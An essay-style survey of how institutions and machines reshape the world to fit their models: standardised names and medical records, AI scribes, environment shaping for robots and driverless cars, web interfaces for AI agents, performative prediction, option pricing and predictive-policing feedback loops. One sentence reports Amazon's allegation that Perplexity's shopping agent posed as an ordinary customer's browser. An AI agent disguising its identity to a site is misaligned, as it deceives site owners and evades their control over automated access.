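Governments have also standardised people's names. In 1849, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, ordered Filipinos to take permanent Spanish surnames. According to Scott, local officials received pages from an alphabetical catalogue, so whole towns ended up with surnames beginning with the same letter. Teachers had to use the new names, and officials and priests could not accept any document without them. The governor wanted a complete list of taxpayers, and expected the list to bring in at least five times its cost every year.

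The library's analyst began with what librarians already did, whereas nobody used most of Clavería's surnames until the decree forced them to. His officials were ordered to record people's previous names but rarely did, and afterwards they had great difficulty tracing who had owned property or paid tax before the change.

But people can have their own reasons to want an accurate record. In medieval England, where Scott says 90% of men might share just six first names, a tax collector could easily ask the same John to pay twice. Since John had to pay anyway, he was better off if the collector could tell him from the other Johns. Scott says legibility also made it easier for states to protect public health and help the poor. For example, a town can't invite every child for a vaccination if it doesn't know which children live there.

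Standard records are also portable. A patient with a penicillin allergy who moves to another town is safer if her new clinic's software recognises the entry in her record than if only her old doctor remembers it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that large-scale economic and political coordination requires people to reduce complicated social relationships to simpler representations, and that the resulting systems can seem monstrous to people with little power over them.

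Scott accepts most of this. He calls such simplifications "the unremarkable tools of modern statecraft", and says that disasters like the collectivisation of Soviet farms also needed an uncritical faith in scientific planning (which he calls high modernism), an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist.

In *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Alexander (2017) asks how much of the argument is left after Scott's many concessions. He says Scott more or less admits to slanting his case, since he grants that the old unplanned cities were deadly and that modern farming has greatly increased harvests. Alexander also finds Scott's range of cases narrow. Most of the good ones concern agriculture or the resettlement of peasants, who often knew their land far better than the officials did. And some sudden reforms from above have succeeded, such as those in Japan after the Meiji Restoration of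 1868.

Scott's book is made up mainly of failures, so it can't show how often standardisation fails. Scott drafted a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a vast American development scheme, but cut it to save space. It would have been a useful test, because the scheme was a high-modernist project in a democracy. Scott's cases are better evidence of how standardisation can fail. In the German forests, for example, planners left something out of their description because it seemed irrelevant, then removed it from the forests themselves because it was in the way.

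Alexander does agree with Scott about psychiatry, his own profession. He finds that patients often know they react to drugs in ways no guideline would predict, such as becoming agitated on a sedative, and will usually explain this if asked. But the next doctor may not learn about such a reaction if the patient's record has no place to enter it.

### Doctors at the keyboard

Agre mentions medical staff among the people who have to work on the border between computing and another discipline, because they must encode their dealings with patients for a hospital's record system. A patient might say she has felt wobbly since Tuesday, mostly when she gets up to feed the baby. Her doctor may have to record this as a diagnosis from a list of codes, a change to a prescription and a reason for a blood test, each in a separate field.

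*Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Christine Sinsky and colleagues, 2016) reports 430 hours of observation of 57 American doctors. During office hours, the doctors spent 27% of their time face to face with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work. In the examination room, they spent 37% of their time on records and desk work. *Tethered to the EHR* (Brian Arndt and colleagues, 2017) used computer logs to study 142 family doctors in Wisconsin, and found that they spent 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour working day using the record system.

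Not all of this time is extra work created by computer recording. Doctors wrote notes on paper too, and reading a test result on a screen is medical work. Comparing countries gives a better idea of how much depends on the rules. In 2021, A Jay Holmgren and colleagues compared clinicians in the United States with clinicians elsewhere who used the same company's software. The Americans actively used it for about 90 minutes a day and the others for about 59. (These totals are much lower than Arndt's because the two studies measured time differently.) The software alone can't explain the gap. American rules about what a note must contain before an insurer will pay probably explain part of it, though the health systems differ in many other ways.

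In 2021, the United States relaxed some of those rules, so that the fee for an office visit no longer depended on how much of the patient's history and examination the doctor had documented. But Nate Apathy and colleagues found little early change in the length of notes or in the time doctors spent on records. Doctors may have kept their old templates and habits. By then, hospital managers, researchers and lawyers had also found uses for the longer notes and had no reason to want shorter ones.

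### Notes drafted from conversation

AI scribes are meant to let doctors talk to patients without typing. The doctor puts a phone or microphone on the desk and has an ordinary conversation. Software transcribes it, a language model drafts a note in the format the medical record requires, and the doctor corrects and signs it. This is Agre's third option, since the software infers what is important instead of requiring people to mark it.

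Two randomised trials published in 2025 found some benefit from AI scribes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Paul Lukac and colleagues gave 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, one of two scribes or neither for two months. Doctors given Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than those given neither, while those given Microsoft's DAX showed no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which probably reduced the effect. In the other trial, by Majid Afshar and colleagues, 66 clinicians began using a scribe at randomly chosen times. With the scribe, they spent roughly half an hour less on documentation each day, and their burnout scores improved.

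These are modest savings. A doctor who spends 90 minutes a day on notes would save about nine minutes at the rate found for Nabla. Participants knew whether they had a scribe, which could have affected their answers about burnout but is less of a problem for times taken from computer logs. The trials provide weaker evidence about accuracy. Some doctors in Los Angeles reported occasional errors that could have affected care, but someone would have to compare the notes with recordings of the visits to count such errors properly.

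A scribe takes over much of the instrumentation but leaves the grammar unchanged. The insurer still requires a diagnosis code, and the pharmacy still needs a dose in milligrams. Similarly, company phone lines have often replaced "press 2 for billing" with "tell us why you're calling". Callers can now explain the problem in their own words, but software then assigns the call to one of the same departments as before.

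Scribes can also change the conversation. The microphone picks up only sound, so a doctor who wants a swollen ankle in the note has to mention it aloud or type it in afterwards. Saying "Your lungs sound clear" used to be a way to reassure the patient, and now it also puts the finding in the note, much as a glance at Agre's screen turned into a command. Patients may well like hearing more of what their doctor has found, but a doctor who feels a lump may not want to describe it aloud before she knows what it is.

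Somebody still has to decide how to fit what the patient said into the record's categories, but with a scribe, the software and its designers make much of that decision. A doctor picking a code from a list may notice that none of them fits, but if the draft already contains a plausible code, she may accept it without considering alternatives. Where insurers pay more for patients with more diagnoses, a hospital also has a financial reason to prefer a scribe that finds as many as possible.

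How much this matters depends on what people do with the note. If the doctor only wants a reminder before the next visit, a clumsy phrase will do little harm, and the scribe may keep details that a form would have left out, such as the patient feeling wobbly when she gets up to feed the baby. For this purpose, scribes do reduce the need for imposition. But if another program will use the note to calculate a dose, somebody has to confirm the patient's weight, the drug and the units, each in its proper field. The doctor then has to follow a grammar again, though perhaps a much shorter one.

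A clinic could go further and keep the recordings. Software could then search them for whatever a later reader needed, so nobody would have to choose all the categories in advance. The patient could talk as she liked, which would reduce capture somewhat, but surveillance would increase considerably because the clinic would have a permanent recording of everything she said about her drinking or her marriage.

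## Building surroundings to suit machines

The lending library made its computer system work mainly by changing what people did. Engineers can also change the objects and places around a machine, which often means people have to adapt less. People can use a dishwasher without learning a grammar of action, though it needs a watertight box, racks of the right size and somebody to load them.

### The dishwasher in its box

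In robotics, an *envelope* is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi extends the term to *enveloping*, which means adapting surroundings to the limited abilities of machines. Floridi (2015), in *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the dishwasher as his simplest example. Engineers built a small closed environment in which a very simple machine can clean dishes, instead of a robot that washes up at the sink as people do. He thinks ironing still takes so long because nobody has found the right envelope for it.

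In Zave and Jackson's terms, the dishwasher's box helps to make domain assumptions true. The design relies on the water staying inside and on the racks holding only dishes that can stand the heat. The door keeps the water in, and the owner chooses what goes in the racks. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, imagines a humanoid robot doing the same job in an ordinary kitchen. It might scrub his new nonstick pan with an abrasive brush, or mistake a tablet computer for a plate and wash it.

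Envelopes, the surroundings built to suit a machine, used to come with the machine or stay inside factories. Floridi argues that they have since spread almost everywhere, as people have added sensors, tags and data that machines can read. Floridi's *Enveloping the World* mentions financial markets, where programs can act in fractions of a second because all the relevant data are already machine-readable. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, argued that driverless vehicles had made early progress because their surroundings had become more suitable, not because the vehicles had become intelligent.

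Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* opens an online discussion of Floridi's 2023 book on the ethics of AI and leads to a later version of the argument. Floridi now says enveloping turns difficult tasks into complex ones. Roughly, a difficult task needs skill, while a complex one needs a lot of computation, which machines can supply. He compares football with chess. People could kick a ball before football had rules, and the rules only forbid some of what players might do. The rules of chess generate every legal move, so a program can learn by playing against itself millions of times.

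Floridi worries about who adapts to whom. He imagines a marriage between A, who does more and more of the housework but is stubborn and intolerant of mistakes, and H, who is flexible and increasingly lazy. The marriage may work, but only because H has arranged everything around A. A stands for the machines and H for their users. Owners of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, might for example end up with round walls and high-legged furniture. (He admits that he would like his own house to be more Roomba-friendly.)

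People already live in rooms shaped by machines. Floridi points out that most rooms have right angles because builders use mass-produced bricks and circular saws that easily cut straight lines. I doubt many people feel oppressed by this. If they don't, adapting to a machine isn't always bad, and we need to know what makes some adaptations worse than others.

### Letting the kitchen remember

People also adapt surroundings to their own limits. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill use *lifeworld* to mean an environment described in terms of the customs people maintain in it. Shops keep butter in the dairy section, so customers don't have to remember where each shop puts it. Nobody can see whether a tongue depressor is sterile, but hospital staff can tell from where it is, because they keep sterile ones in paper wrappers and throw used ones in the bin.

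Agre and Horswill show mathematically how such customs save computation. Their program, Toast, simulates a cook who makes breakfasts to order. They describe an environment as a set of states and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. With a single egg to scramble, the policy is a very short table:

| State of the egg | Action |
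|---|---|
| Unbroken | Break it |
| Broken | Beat it |
| Beaten | Heat it |
| Cooked | Do nothing |

Suppose the kitchen has 12 eggs (a number chosen here for illustration). Each can be in any of four states, so there are 4¹², or about 17 million, combinations. The cook also has to know which egg it was working on. It could store this in memory, but one version of Toast uses a convention instead. Eggs in use are on the counter or in the pan, and the rest are in the fridge. The cook turns to the work area, looks for an egg and follows the table. After an interruption it can look again, because the egg's position shows that it is in use.

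Let s′ be a state of the full kitchen, and let π be the operation of ignoring everything except the egg in the work area. Let a be an action in a kitchen with only one egg, such as breaking it, and let a′ be the corresponding action in the full kitchen. The short table works in the full kitchen if

π(a′(s′)) = a(π(s′))

for every action and every state in which the convention holds. On the left, the cook breaks the egg in the full kitchen, and then we ignore everything else. On the right, we ignore everything else first, and the cook breaks the egg in the simple kitchen. If both sides always agree, the cook can choose its actions without considering the other 11 eggs.

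The convention fails if somebody leaves a spare egg on the counter, because the cook may then break an egg nobody ordered. So "eggs in the work area are in use" is a domain assumption, but an unusual one, since the cook helps keep it true by taking out only the eggs it needs.

Keeping up a convention takes work, even when nobody benefits. Agre and Horswill note that a hospital that happened to have no patients would still disinfect its bathrooms. They don't claim that anyone could live entirely by such conventions, since people improvise when the usual tools fail, for example by prising off a lid with a spoon. But their analysis makes Floridi's marriage analogy seem less peculiar, because somebody who always keeps her keys in the same pocket has also adapted a small part of the world to her own limited memory.

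### An envelope as a condition of use

Floridi uses envelopes to explain why machines succeed. Robbins argues that a machine needs one before it is acceptable to use it at all. He is responding to demands that AI systems explain their decisions. A program that classifies photographs of moles may detect cancer better than a dermatologist because it doesn't depend on reasons that people could put into words. Robbins thinks doctors can use it without an explanation if they know five things:

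- the data its developers trained it on
- the inputs it can receive
- its function
- its possible outputs
- the boundaries within which it operates

The training data matter because developers trained such programs mostly on pictures of fair-skinned patients, and the programs do worse on darker skin.

Robbins thinks people can tolerate almost any input to a machine if its possible outputs are harmless. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, can only produce a legal move, so connecting it to security cameras all over the world wouldn't matter. This suggests that the owner of an AI assistant that reads email could let it write replies but not send them, since nobody can list all the messages it might receive.

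One of the machines Robbins considers acceptable analyzes emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He says that if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without the machine, which is true only if the operator keeps listening as carefully as before. An operator who has learned to trust the machine may listen less carefully when it gives no alert, and the operator's habits aren't among the five things Robbins wants people to know.

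He accepts that an envelope can be unethical. He says people shouldn't use a machine if the right envelope for it would be too hard to build. In 2019 he thought this was true of driverless cars, because a proper envelope would exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers from the road.

### Moving the rug

An envelope can also protect things that a machine's designers left out of its model. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, give the example of a robot that pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible and dirties a rug on the way. Its model includes the box and the route but nothing about the rug. Changing the model might mean returning the robot to its manufacturer, so it may be easier for the owner to change the room. (They report that Amazon helped its warehouse robots by covering skylights to reduce glare and moving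 air-conditioning units so that they blew to the side.)

Their method, *environment shaping*, alternates between the robot and its owner:

1. The robot plans the best way to do its task and shows the owner some sample runs.
2. The owner estimates the damage. If it is within a limit that she has set, she leaves the room as it is.
3. Otherwise, she picks the most useful change from a list, such as moving the rug or covering it with a protective sheet.
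4. The robot plans again. If it can no longer do its task well enough, or the damage hasn't fallen, she reverses the change and tries another.

The usefulness of a change is the reduction in damage minus the cost. Suppose the robot's usual route causes damage worth 15 points, and the rug covers 10 units of floor. In one simulation, covering the rug with a sheet costs 0.2 points per unit and removing it costs 0.4. If both prevent all the damage, the sheet is worth 15 − 2 = 13 points and removal 15 − 4 = 11, so the owner should choose the sheet. The robot's plan stays the same because its model does not include the rug.

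In the box-pushing simulation, five sample runs were enough to find a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's plan. The researchers also tried letting a person disapprove individual actions. This helped only if the robot could generalise from the feedback; otherwise it often replaced a disapproved action with one that was just as bad. Shaping the environment had a further advantage in a driving simulation with up to 300 cars, where filling a pothole once helped every car that used the road.

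Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people online and received 180 valid responses about each of two machines. About 74% were willing to put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 64% of those, or slightly under half of all respondents, would pay $10 for it. Over 92% were willing to install a pothole sensor for a driverless car. But the sensor limits the car's speed, so installing it is closer to changing the machine than changing the road. People's survey answers may also differ from what they would do at home.

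The method assumes that the damage isn't dangerous, that the owner notices it, and that she thinks of a good change. If a plastic sheet makes the floor slippery and nobody has counted that as a drawback, the method may still recommend the sheet.

Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) allows any measure of success, and the person changing the environment may be helping the agent, competing with it or indifferent to it. Between equally good solutions, it chooses the one with fewer changes. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024) uses a model of the human to choose a change, so nobody has to answer questions or pick from a list. But the choice then depends on how accurate that model is.

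### Driverless cars on ordinary roads

If machines succeed mainly because of their surroundings, more capable machines should need less help from those surroundings. Driverless cars are a good test because Floridi made a fairly specific forecast about them. In *Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), he thought it more feasible, at least somewhere like an airport, to make road signs send radio signals than to build cars that could read ordinary signs in any weather. He argued that companies and governments should re-engineer whole environments, and wrote in the abstract that "only then" will such cars become ordinary.

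By the end of 2025, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying passengers without a driver in parts of five American metropolitan areas, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Its surroundings looked like this:

| | Waymo's service by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mapped | Lanes, kerbs, crossings, signs and traffic lights, in detail, before a service opened |
| Restricted | Cars kept to set service areas, and the public could not take motorway trips until November 2025 |
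| Built | Depots and charging points |
| Left as they were | Ordinary signs and traffic lights, pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers |

So Waymo didn't need the rebuilt roads that Floridi expected or the empty ones that Robbins described. Tesla says its cars don't depend on such detailed maps, but it began its own service in Austin in June 2025 in a limited area, with an employee in the front passenger seat. Such restrictions partly reflect what the cars can do, but companies also need permits and may want to expand cautiously.

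Floridi could reply that the maps are part of an envelope, since he counts the accumulation of data as enveloping. But rebuilding a road changes the world to suit the machine, while a map has to match the world. If workers move a kerb, Waymo has to correct its map. And if collecting data about a place is enough to envelop it, almost any successful machine will confirm the theory.

His better reply is that engineers enveloped the roads for human drivers long ago. Lane markings, standard signs and traffic lights make driving easier, and driverless cars now use them too. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that so many requests came at once that the answers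 were late. Both the working lights and the remote staff had been part of the cars' envelope. Waymo said it would change its software, which would make the cars less dependent on both.

Robbins objected to driverless cars because nobody can list the situations they will meet. That is still true, but there is now evidence from their driving records. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that the company's cars had considerably fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than they estimated human drivers would have had. Waymo made this comparison itself, and it applies only to the kinds of places where its cars have driven. Even so, a long record of safe driving seems a reasonable substitute for a complete list of situations, provided somebody can collect it without putting people at much risk.

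### Web pages for people and interfaces for agents

An AI agent can operate a web page made for people by looking at an image of the screen, then clicking and typing, or it can use an interface made for software, which accepts requests in a fixed format. To book a train through the web page, the agent may have to close a pop-up, find a calendar and work out which month it shows. Through the software interface, it only has to send the two stations and the date.

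Agents have become much better at the first method. On OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary computer programs, Anthropic reported 42% for Claude Sonnet 4, 61% for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and about 73% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. People managed about 72% in the original study. (The benchmark's maintainers have revised the tasks since then, so the comparison is rough.)

Software interfaces can still help agents. In *Beyond Browsing* (2025), Yueqi Song and colleagues compared browsing with using software interfaces on test sites modelled on real types of website. Agents that could do both completed 38.9% of tasks, over 24 percentage points more than agents that could only browse. The agents used a 2024 model, so the difference may be smaller now.

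Meanwhile, companies have been building more for agents, not less. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for programs to offer AI systems a list of available actions, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. In early 2026, Google began testing a way for web pages to offer such lists in its Chrome browser. Abler agents may need these adaptations less, but they also make them more worthwhile. Suppose a change costs C and saves s on each task, and agents do n tasks. The change pays for itself if

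n × s > C.

A more capable agent may have less trouble with the old surroundings, which reduces s, but people will also give it more to do, which increases n.

*EnvOpt* (2026) applies this idea to programming. In one task, a designer has to help an agent fix bugs in a Python library in at least 20% fewer steps. The designer can't change the agent, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash and has at most 40 steps per bug, but can reorganise the code, describe it differently or add tools. In a hypothetical example, if the agent took 25 steps per bug on average at one cent each, a 20% cut would save five cents per bug, and a $1,000 reorganisation would pay for itself after 20,000 bugs.

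The designer's instructions are to "be bold", whereas Saisubramanian and Zilberstein wanted modest changes. Bold changes are less risky in code than in a living room, because programmers can restore the code from a copy. But if people also work on the code, a layout that saves the agent steps may slow them down, and the step count won't measure the delay.

Some adaptations remain useful however capable the agent is. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) proposes databases in which agents can try out changes on a separate branch without corrupting the shared data, and in which fixed rules control how agents access, combine and release information. Agents would also leave behind indexes and other aids that reduce the work of later tasks, as Toast's cook leaves an egg where it will find it again. Even a capable agent with wide access can make serious mistakes, and the branches and rules limit the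 damage.

A site's owner may also object to an agent that is able to use the site. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent used Amazon's site while passing for an ordinary customer's browser. Even if agents can use the ordinary pages well, an owner has a reason to build a separate interface for them, because it lets the owner decide what they may do. This control may not benefit customers, who might want an agent that compares prices in ways the owner dislikes.

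### When adaptation does harm

In the rug example, the person who changes the room also owns the robot and lives with the result. On public roads, these are often different people. Robbins fears that cities will spend more and more on special roads for driverless cars, while people who can't afford the cars drive on roads that nobody repairs. The special roads would still be justified under the calculation of damage minus cost if nobody counted those drivers' losses. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) recommend involving the public in transport planning, so that the companies and officials leading the change respond to more than a few groups.

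Changes made for machines can also help people whom the old surroundings served poorly. In October 2025, OpenAI advised website owners to label their buttons and menus with the tags that screen readers use, because its browser agent uses them too. Following this advice makes an online shop easier for blind customers to use. But if the shop builds a separate interface for agents and then neglects its ordinary pages, shopping gets harder for everyone who doesn't use an agent, including blind customers.

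Changes that are hard to undo need better evidence beforehand. Environment shaping involves trying each change provisionally, which is easy with a plastic sheet, but reopening a street to pedestrians after its shops have closed is much harder. Permanent changes are also a poor investment if the machines are improving quickly. A city that had fitted all its road signs with radio transmitters in 2019 would have paid for something Waymo's cars have operated without.

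The old surroundings may also contain information that nobody has written down. Agre and Horswill mention people who leave things by the door to remember to take them to work. A robot vacuum cleaner works best on a clear floor, so a family that buys one may start tidying the hall every evening. Whoever tidies may put away a parcel that somebody else left there as a reminder, and the parcel won't get posted. The family can agree to keep reminders on a table instead, but only after somebody has realized why the parcel was on the floor.

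## Predictions that change what they predict

A family that clears its hall for a robot vacuum cleaner knows it is changing the house, but a forecast can change the world without anyone meaning it to. If a newspaper reports that a bank is about to fail, and depositors believe the report and withdraw their money, the bank may fail because of the report.

Forecasts have a word-to-world direction of fit, meaning they are supposed to match what happens. But people act on forecasts, and some of these actions affect the outcome.

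Developers of machine learning systems usually assume that predictions don't affect the outcomes being predicted. They train a model on past data and expect future data to come from the same source. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues replaced this assumption with a theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes, which they call performative. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

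### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

In ordinary statistics, the data come from a fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ), where θ stands for the settings of a predictive model, because the data depend on which model people are using. They call a model *stable* if it is the best one for the data that appear while it is in use, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. An *optimal* model is the one with the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use produces.

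In an invented example, a video service's model is a single number, θ, which is its forecast of how many minutes a user will watch each evening. The service queues up θ minutes of video. A longer queue makes her viewing time longer on average and less variable, with a mean of 10 + 0.5θ and a variance of 40 − θ, for any θ from 0 to 30. The service measures its error as the average squared difference between forecast and outcome over many evenings, which equals the variance plus the square of the gap between the mean and the forecast.

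The service starts with a forecast of 0. It observes a mean of 10 minutes, so it changes the forecast to 10, which is the best forecast for those data. But now the user has a queue and watches for 15 minutes on average. The service retrains again:

| Forecast (θ) | Mean viewing time | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 140 |
| 10 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 25 | 31.25 |
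| 17.5 | 18.75 | 22.5 | 24.06 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 22 | 21 | 18 | 19 |

Successive rounds of retraining produce forecasts of 10, 15 and 17.5 minutes, approaching a stable value of 20. If the service forecasts 20 minutes, the user watches for 20 minutes on average, so an analyst who checks the logs will find nothing to correct.

The optimal forecast is 22. The average error for a forecast θ is

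(10 + 0.5θ − θ)² + (40 − θ) = 140 − 11θ + 0.25θ²,

which is smallest at θ = 22. The user then watches for 21 minutes on average, so the forecast is too high by 1. That adds 1 to the error, but the variance falls by 2 because her evenings have become more alike. The service predicts better by being slightly wrong and making her more predictable. Retraining would undo this. An analyst who noticed that the mean was 21 would lower the forecast to 21, then to 20.5, and eventually back to 20.

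Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example of a coin whose bias grows with the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the coin lands heads about 77% of the time. Overstating the chance of heads lowers the prediction error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

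"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. The calculation does not depend on whether the user wants to spend an extra minute watching videos.

### When retraining settles down

Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the data, the most that the distribution can shift, in "earth mover's distance", when θ changes by one unit. With each distribution pictured as a pile of earth, this is the average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. γ is the least curvature of the error measure around its lowest point, so a large γ means that the error rises steeply as θ moves away from the best value. β limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the data or θ change, so a large β means that new data can change the model a lot.

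Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero. For the video service, the slope of the squared error changes by 2 for each unit of change in the forecast or the outcome, so γ and β are both 2. If viewing times roughly follow a bell curve, ε is about 0.5, because a forecast one minute higher moves the mean by half a minute. The distance from the stable forecast of 20 minutes therefore halves each round, from 20 minutes to 10 and then to 5.

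Suppose instead that long queues put the user off, and her mean viewing time is 10 − θ. A forecast of 0 leads to a mean of 10, which becomes the next forecast and leads to a mean of 0, so the service alternates between the two forever. A forecast of 5 would be stable, but retraining never reaches it because ε is now 1, equal to γ/β. Road traffic can behave like this if an app predicts that a route will be clear and sends everyone down it.

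The theorem also requires γ to be above zero and β to be finite. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that if any of the conditions fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that retraining will settle down. It may still do so. Large neural networks generally don't meet the condition on γ, so for them the theorem mainly shows what can go wrong.

A stable model may still be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together, as 20 and 22 are, if the data are not very sensitive and the error measure is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable model can also have the highest error of all, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large once ε exceeds γ/(2β), well within the range where retraining still converges. This happens in our example if we change the user's variance to 40 − (θ − 20)²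 for forecasts between 17 and 23, so that she is most erratic when the forecast is exactly 20. Retraining still leads to 20, because it only follows the mean, and the error there is 40. At 23 the error would be 33.25. A company that sees its model settle down could easily conclude that it has become accurate.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same model twice produces the same data both times. This would be false if the user formed habits that lasted after the queue got shorter.

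### Option prices in Chicago

Option pricing is a well-documented case of a theory changing the market it described. A *call option* is the right to buy a share at a fixed price up to a set date. In 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a way to calculate what such an option should cost.

Suppose that a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 in a month, and that loans carry no interest. An option to buy the share for $100 will then be worth either $10 or nothing. A trader borrows $45, adds $5 of her own, and buys half a share. In a month, the half share will be worth $55 or $45. After repaying the loan, she will have $10 or nothing, as if she had bought the option. So the option should cost $5, however likely the share is to rise. If somebody will pay $6 for the option, she can sell them one, put $5 towards the half share, and keep $1 whatever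 happens. Traders call this *arbitrage*. If enough of them do it, their selling pushes the price of the option down towards $5.

Black, Scholes and Merton worked this out for a share price that moves continuously and a trader who constantly adjusts how many shares they hold. Their formula uses the terms of the option, the share's current price, the interest rate and the share's volatility, which is how much its price fluctuates.

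At first, the formula matched real prices only roughly. Black and Scholes tested it on a New York broker's records and found systematic differences. When an organised options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices there initially fitted the formula even worse. MacKenzie (2003) reports in *An Equation and Its Worlds* that by the second half of the 1970s the differences had become too small to matter economically.

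MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue in *Constructing a market, performing theory* that the formula succeeded because the market changed to fit it, not because it described a pattern that already existed. One reason the market changed was arbitrage. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, and traders used them to find options that were expensive or cheap compared with others on the same share. They sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones, which moved the prices of both towards those on the sheets.

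The market also came to resemble the one in the theory. Black and Scholes had assumed that trading cost nothing, that anyone could borrow the full price of a share at the lowest rate of interest, and that selling borrowed shares carried no penalty. In 1973 all of this was far from true, and American rules prohibited investors from buying shares entirely on credit. According to MacKenzie, regulators later exempted options dealers from this ban, as long as their holdings of shares were close to what the theory recommended. The theory thus helped make one of its own domain assumptions true. It also made options trading respectable. A lawyer for the Chicago exchange recalled that after Black and Scholes he never heard the word "gambling" in connection with options.

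Then, on 19 October 1987, American share prices collapsed. The Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% in a day, and futures on another index, the S&P 500, fell by 29%. Under the theory's assumption about how share prices move, the fall in those futures had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Afterwards, option prices moved away from those given by the formula. If the formula were right, the volatility calculated from an option's price would be the same for all options on the same share with the same expiry date, but since 1987 it has differed between them. Options that protect their owners against a crash cost more than the formula predicts.

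In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) uses "Barnesian performativity" (after the sociologist Barry Barnes) for cases where using a theory makes the world more like the theory, and "counterperformativity" for cases where using it makes the world less like the theory. The 1987 stock market crash may be a case of counterperformativity. Many institutions had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy based on option theory that was meant to limit their losses by selling as prices fell. If their selling deepened the crash, then using the theory helped make the market fit it less well. But MacKenzie concludes that nobody can determine how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash.

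MacKenzie argues that if the formula had simply been the right way to price options, and traders had taken a few years to learn it, the fit should not have got worse again. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out that traders learned in 1987 that crashes were much more likely than the formula assumed, and corrected their prices. MacKenzie replies that the change in prices was too large for this to explain completely.

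Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, gives the formula less credit. He finds that traders already valued and hedged options in similar ways before 1973, and that the formula refined their methods. He attributes the boom in options mainly to the new exchanges, though he finds that the theory helped.

MacKenzie doesn't think that just any formula could have made itself true. If Black and Scholes had doubled every price through an algebra mistake, people who bought at those prices would have kept losing money to others. People who act on a forecast can move the world towards it only as far as they can afford to.

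### Sending police where police found crime

A prediction can also change the data without changing the world. Some American police forces have used software to predict where crimes will happen, and sent patrols there. The software learns partly from the crimes those patrols discover, and patrols can discover crimes only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process mathematically.

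In the simplest version, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B.

1. Each morning, the officer draws a ball at random, goes to the neighbourhood it stands for, and puts the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.
3. The share of each colour in the urn serves as the forecast of where crime will be.

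Even if crime is equally common in both places, the share of red balls settles at a random value, not necessarily half. The odds of each value depend on the balls the urn started with. If it started with one of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so the officer could easily spend 90% of her time in one neighbourhood by chance.

If crime is slightly more common in one neighbourhood, the result is worse. Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so B should get about 52% of them, but its share approaches 100%. Every crime found in B makes another visit to B more likely, and visits to A become too rare for the crimes found there to correct the imbalance.

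Crime itself never changes in this model. The forecast "the police will find nearly all crimes in B" comes true because nearly all the police are in B. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the forecast is stable, but only as a forecast of police records. Anyone who compared the forecasts with those records would find that they agreed.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California. They started from past police records and used estimates of drug use to stand in for the true amount of crime. Patrols should have split 57% to 43% between the two areas with the most records, but the urn model ended up sending all of them to the first area. They tested PredPol, a commercial program, in the same way. Its results fluctuated wildly from run to run and also failed to settle at the right split.

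Police also learn about crimes from residents, who can call from anywhere. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports reduce the error but don't remove it. The remaining error can be small. If reports count for as much as discoveries in the example with 10% and 11%, their formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols, against a correct share of 52.4%. But this result assumes that residents of both neighbourhoods report crimes equally reliably. If people in A have given up calling the police, their reports will repeat the error.

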